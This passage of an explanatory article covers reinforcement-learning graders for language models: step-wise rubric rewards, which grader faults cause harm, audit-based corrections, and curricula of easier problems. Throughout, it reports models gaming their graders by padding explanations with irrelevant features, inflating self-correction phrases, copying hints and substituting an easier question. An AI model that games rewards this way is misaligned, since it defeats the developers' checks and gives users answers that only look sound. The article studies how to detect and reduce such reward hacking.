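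To reward steps separately, the researchers had GPT-5 write several solutions to each of about 16,000 problems, compare the successful solutions with the failed ones, and write a rubric for each problem. During training, a smaller model judged which criteria a solution met and at which step. The training program compared each step's score with the scores for the same-numbered step in other solutions, then applied the result only to that step's tokens. It calculated the advantage for a right final answer separately.

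The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer plus rubric scores for steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The evidence that the reasoning improved is much weaker, because it comes from one solution to each of 30 competition problems. All 14 correct answers from the model trained on steps had sound reasoning, compared with 10 of 12 from the model trained on whole-response scores.

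Xie and colleagues also report that rewarding steps reduced "looping", in which a model keeps rewriting or rechecking its work. The rate over 960 solutions was 48% with whole-response scores and 27% with step scores. However, the untrained model's rate was 57%, so rubric training did not create looping. Visible checking can be another easy way to satisfy a rubric, and phrases of self-correction did become much more common after training. Their average number per solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4 with whole-response scores and to 14.8 with step scores.

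A step reward can be as narrow as an answer reward. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Their step reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and used GPT-4o to help assess the reasoning on 45 of them.

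| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 56% |
| Answer only | 54% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49% | Not reported |
| Half steps, half answer | 57% | Not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61% | 60% |
| Steps only | 64% | 22% |

The model trained only on steps gave the most right answers but reasoned validly least often, although the paper's abstract describes its reasoning as better. The model wrote long chains of reasoning that often contradicted themselves, perhaps because the reward checked individual calculations but not whether they fitted together. With 45 questions, each figure for valid reasoning has a margin of error of 12 to 15 percentage points. The gap between 22% and 60% is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions, but it could reflect chance differences between training runs, since each reward was used in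 only one.

Step rewards improved the reasoning much more in the earlier logic experiment, where a formal prover checked whether each step followed from what came before.

### Which grader faults do damage

Not every fault in a grader needs fixing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares faults on a task where a program can calculate the true score of every explanation. An access rule allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and past violations. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. The explanation's true score falls if it omits a relevant feature or cites an irrelevant one.

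Before training, the researchers gave each grader pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with each grader for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.73. Where the last column has a second figure, it comes from a repeat run.

| Grader | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
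|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.84, 0.91 |
| A language model that picks out the cited features | 9% | 0.87 |
| Exact, but missing one part of the access rule | 2–4% | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 3% | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 14% | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 31% | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |
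| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 13% | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.67, 0.64 |

The graders in the last two rows didn't penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when three determined the decision. Under the last grader, it was answering "Which features are enough to settle this?", which it could easily do by citing nearly all of them. When the grader checked only the decision, almost every response passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

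Graders that usually ranked explanations in the right order did little harm, even when their scores were wrong. This makes sense because GRPO only compares responses within a group. Graders that scored too generously did about twice as much harm as graders that scored too harshly, at the same rate of wrong preferences and after adjusting for steps in which the model learned nothing.

That ratio and the size of the harm are both uncertain. The grader in the last row lowered the model's score by an average of 0.22 points in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with a second implementation. The drop exceeded two standard errors in seven of those ten. A trainer can use the test before training to rank graders, but not to predict how much harm one will do.

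### Auditing accepted responses

If no available grader can check a requirement, someone has to check it by reading responses. Moya and colleagues propose a way to use these audits during training. In each round, the trainer checks a random sample of accepted responses for errors. The program uses those errors to estimate h, the direction of weight change that most rapidly increases the rate of accepted errors. If the trainer audits a quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times to account for errors in the responses that weren't audited.

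Simply moving the weights away from h can also make correct responses less common, because both kinds depend on the same weights. The correction therefore leaves out the part of h that would change the overall acceptance rate:

correction = −λ(h − (g·h ÷ ‖g‖²)g)

Here g is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, g·h is the dot product, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so if the correction does not change the acceptance rate, accepted errors can fall only if accepted correct responses rise by the same amount.

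The researchers tested this on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had cut correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table shows average correctness over five runs with audits.

| Accepted responses audited | Full correction | Simpler correction, using h alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The full correction mainly raised correctness faster than the simpler one, which ended with correctness at least as high. When the researchers audited every accepted response, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85% with the full correction and 66% with the simpler one. When they audited a quarter of accepted responses, the full correction needed only 72 labels per run on average.

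This was a favourable test because the model had half a billion parameters, the labels were perfect, and both correct answers and copied hints were common from the start. If only 1% of accepted responses had been wrong, 72 random audits would have missed every error about half the time. The mathematical guarantee also requires that the audits cover all the accepted errors, that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward, and that the grader never rejects a correct response. Partial audits can still work if the errors they find point the correction in the right direction.

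### The cost of being stricter

A stricter grader may reject honest answers. Suppose that in the drug example, careful responses pass 80% of the time and responses that name the usual drug pass 90% of the time. A new grader checks the reasons too, which lowers the pass rate for naming the usual drug to 65%. If it also wrongly rejects a quarter of the careful responses that used to pass, their pass rate drops to 60%, and training still favours the shortcut.

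Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that added random errors to the grading of grade-school mathematics. In that study, rejecting right answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. A better grader can reduce both kinds of error. In the rubric study, the strong grader wrongly rejected 3.2% of medical criteria, compared with 6.8% for the weak one, and also wrongly accepted fewer.

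A stricter grader can also slow learning. If 30% of attempts pass, only 6% of groups of eight contain no passing attempt. If the stricter grader lowers the pass rate to 5%, 66% of groups contain none, and the model learns nothing from those groups when the reward is pass-or-fail.

### Training on easier versions on purpose

One remedy for this is to train the model on easier versions of the hard problems, which can teach the original task even though it may seem to encourage question substitution. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used 958 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. It presented each problem in four formats, from easiest to hardest: four answer choices, ten answer choices, a partly filled-in answer, and the original form. The model moved to the next format of a problem once at least half of its attempts at the current one were correct.

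On hard problems in their original form, accuracy rose from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for a small Llama model. Training directly on the original problems raised Qwen's accuracy to 6.4% and left Llama's at zero. Across six benchmarks, including the hard problems, Qwen's average rose from 35.9% to 40.9% and Llama's from 13.2% to 17.7%, while direct training lowered both averages.

Several features of the design probably helped the skill transfer. Every version had the same answer as the original, and the model had to write out that answer instead of choosing a letter. Mixing formats also mattered. In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions and tested it on other hard problems. Its accuracy was 15.7% before training, 14.8% after training on four-option questions alone, 16.2% after training on partly completed answers alone, and 18.4% after training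 on both. Raising the difficulty gradually helped too, since progress levelled off when the proportions of the four formats stayed fixed.

This model answers the version it was given instead of substituting another, and the developer tests it on the original. A model cannot solve the original by eliminating options, so the gains there are not just better guessing. But the study graded only final answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning was sound.

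A developer who finds substitution has most reason to use easier versions of the question when the model rarely succeeds at the original. Easier versions can make honest attempts pass more often, but they don't fix the grader. If the final stage of training still rewards the shortcut, the model may return to it.

### Repeating the audit

A changed grader has new gaps, so the tester has to list again what it checks and what it would wrongly accept. For example, if the drug grader now checks for a mention of the kidneys, the new neighbouring question may be "What can I say about this patient's kidneys?" A response could discuss the kidneys but still name the usual drug, regardless of the patient's kidney results. The tester can check for this with a new set of altered patient histories.

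Before any training, the tester can also give the grader pairs of responses, as Arunkumar and colleagues did. Suppose a pharmacist has ranked the responses in 100 pairs, and the grader scores the better response higher in 70, ties in 20 and scores the worse response higher in 10. Its error rate is 20%, counting each tie as half an error. The pairs should include padded answers, which a grader may score too high, and careful answers in unusual formats, which it may score too low. The tester should also measure how often honest attempts and easier answers pass, since both rates will have changed.

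It is safer to restart training from a copy of the model saved before the substitution appeared, because the existing model may keep the habit. The developer then trains matched copies with the old and new graders and compares them on questions that neither copy has seen. Some of the judging must be independent of the new grader, or the model will seem to improve merely by learning what that grader accepts. Experts who compare whole responses without the rubric can catch faults that the rubric omits. Testing copies saved throughout training also matters, because a single test at step 200 of the weak-grader medical run would have measured the model when its performance was best.
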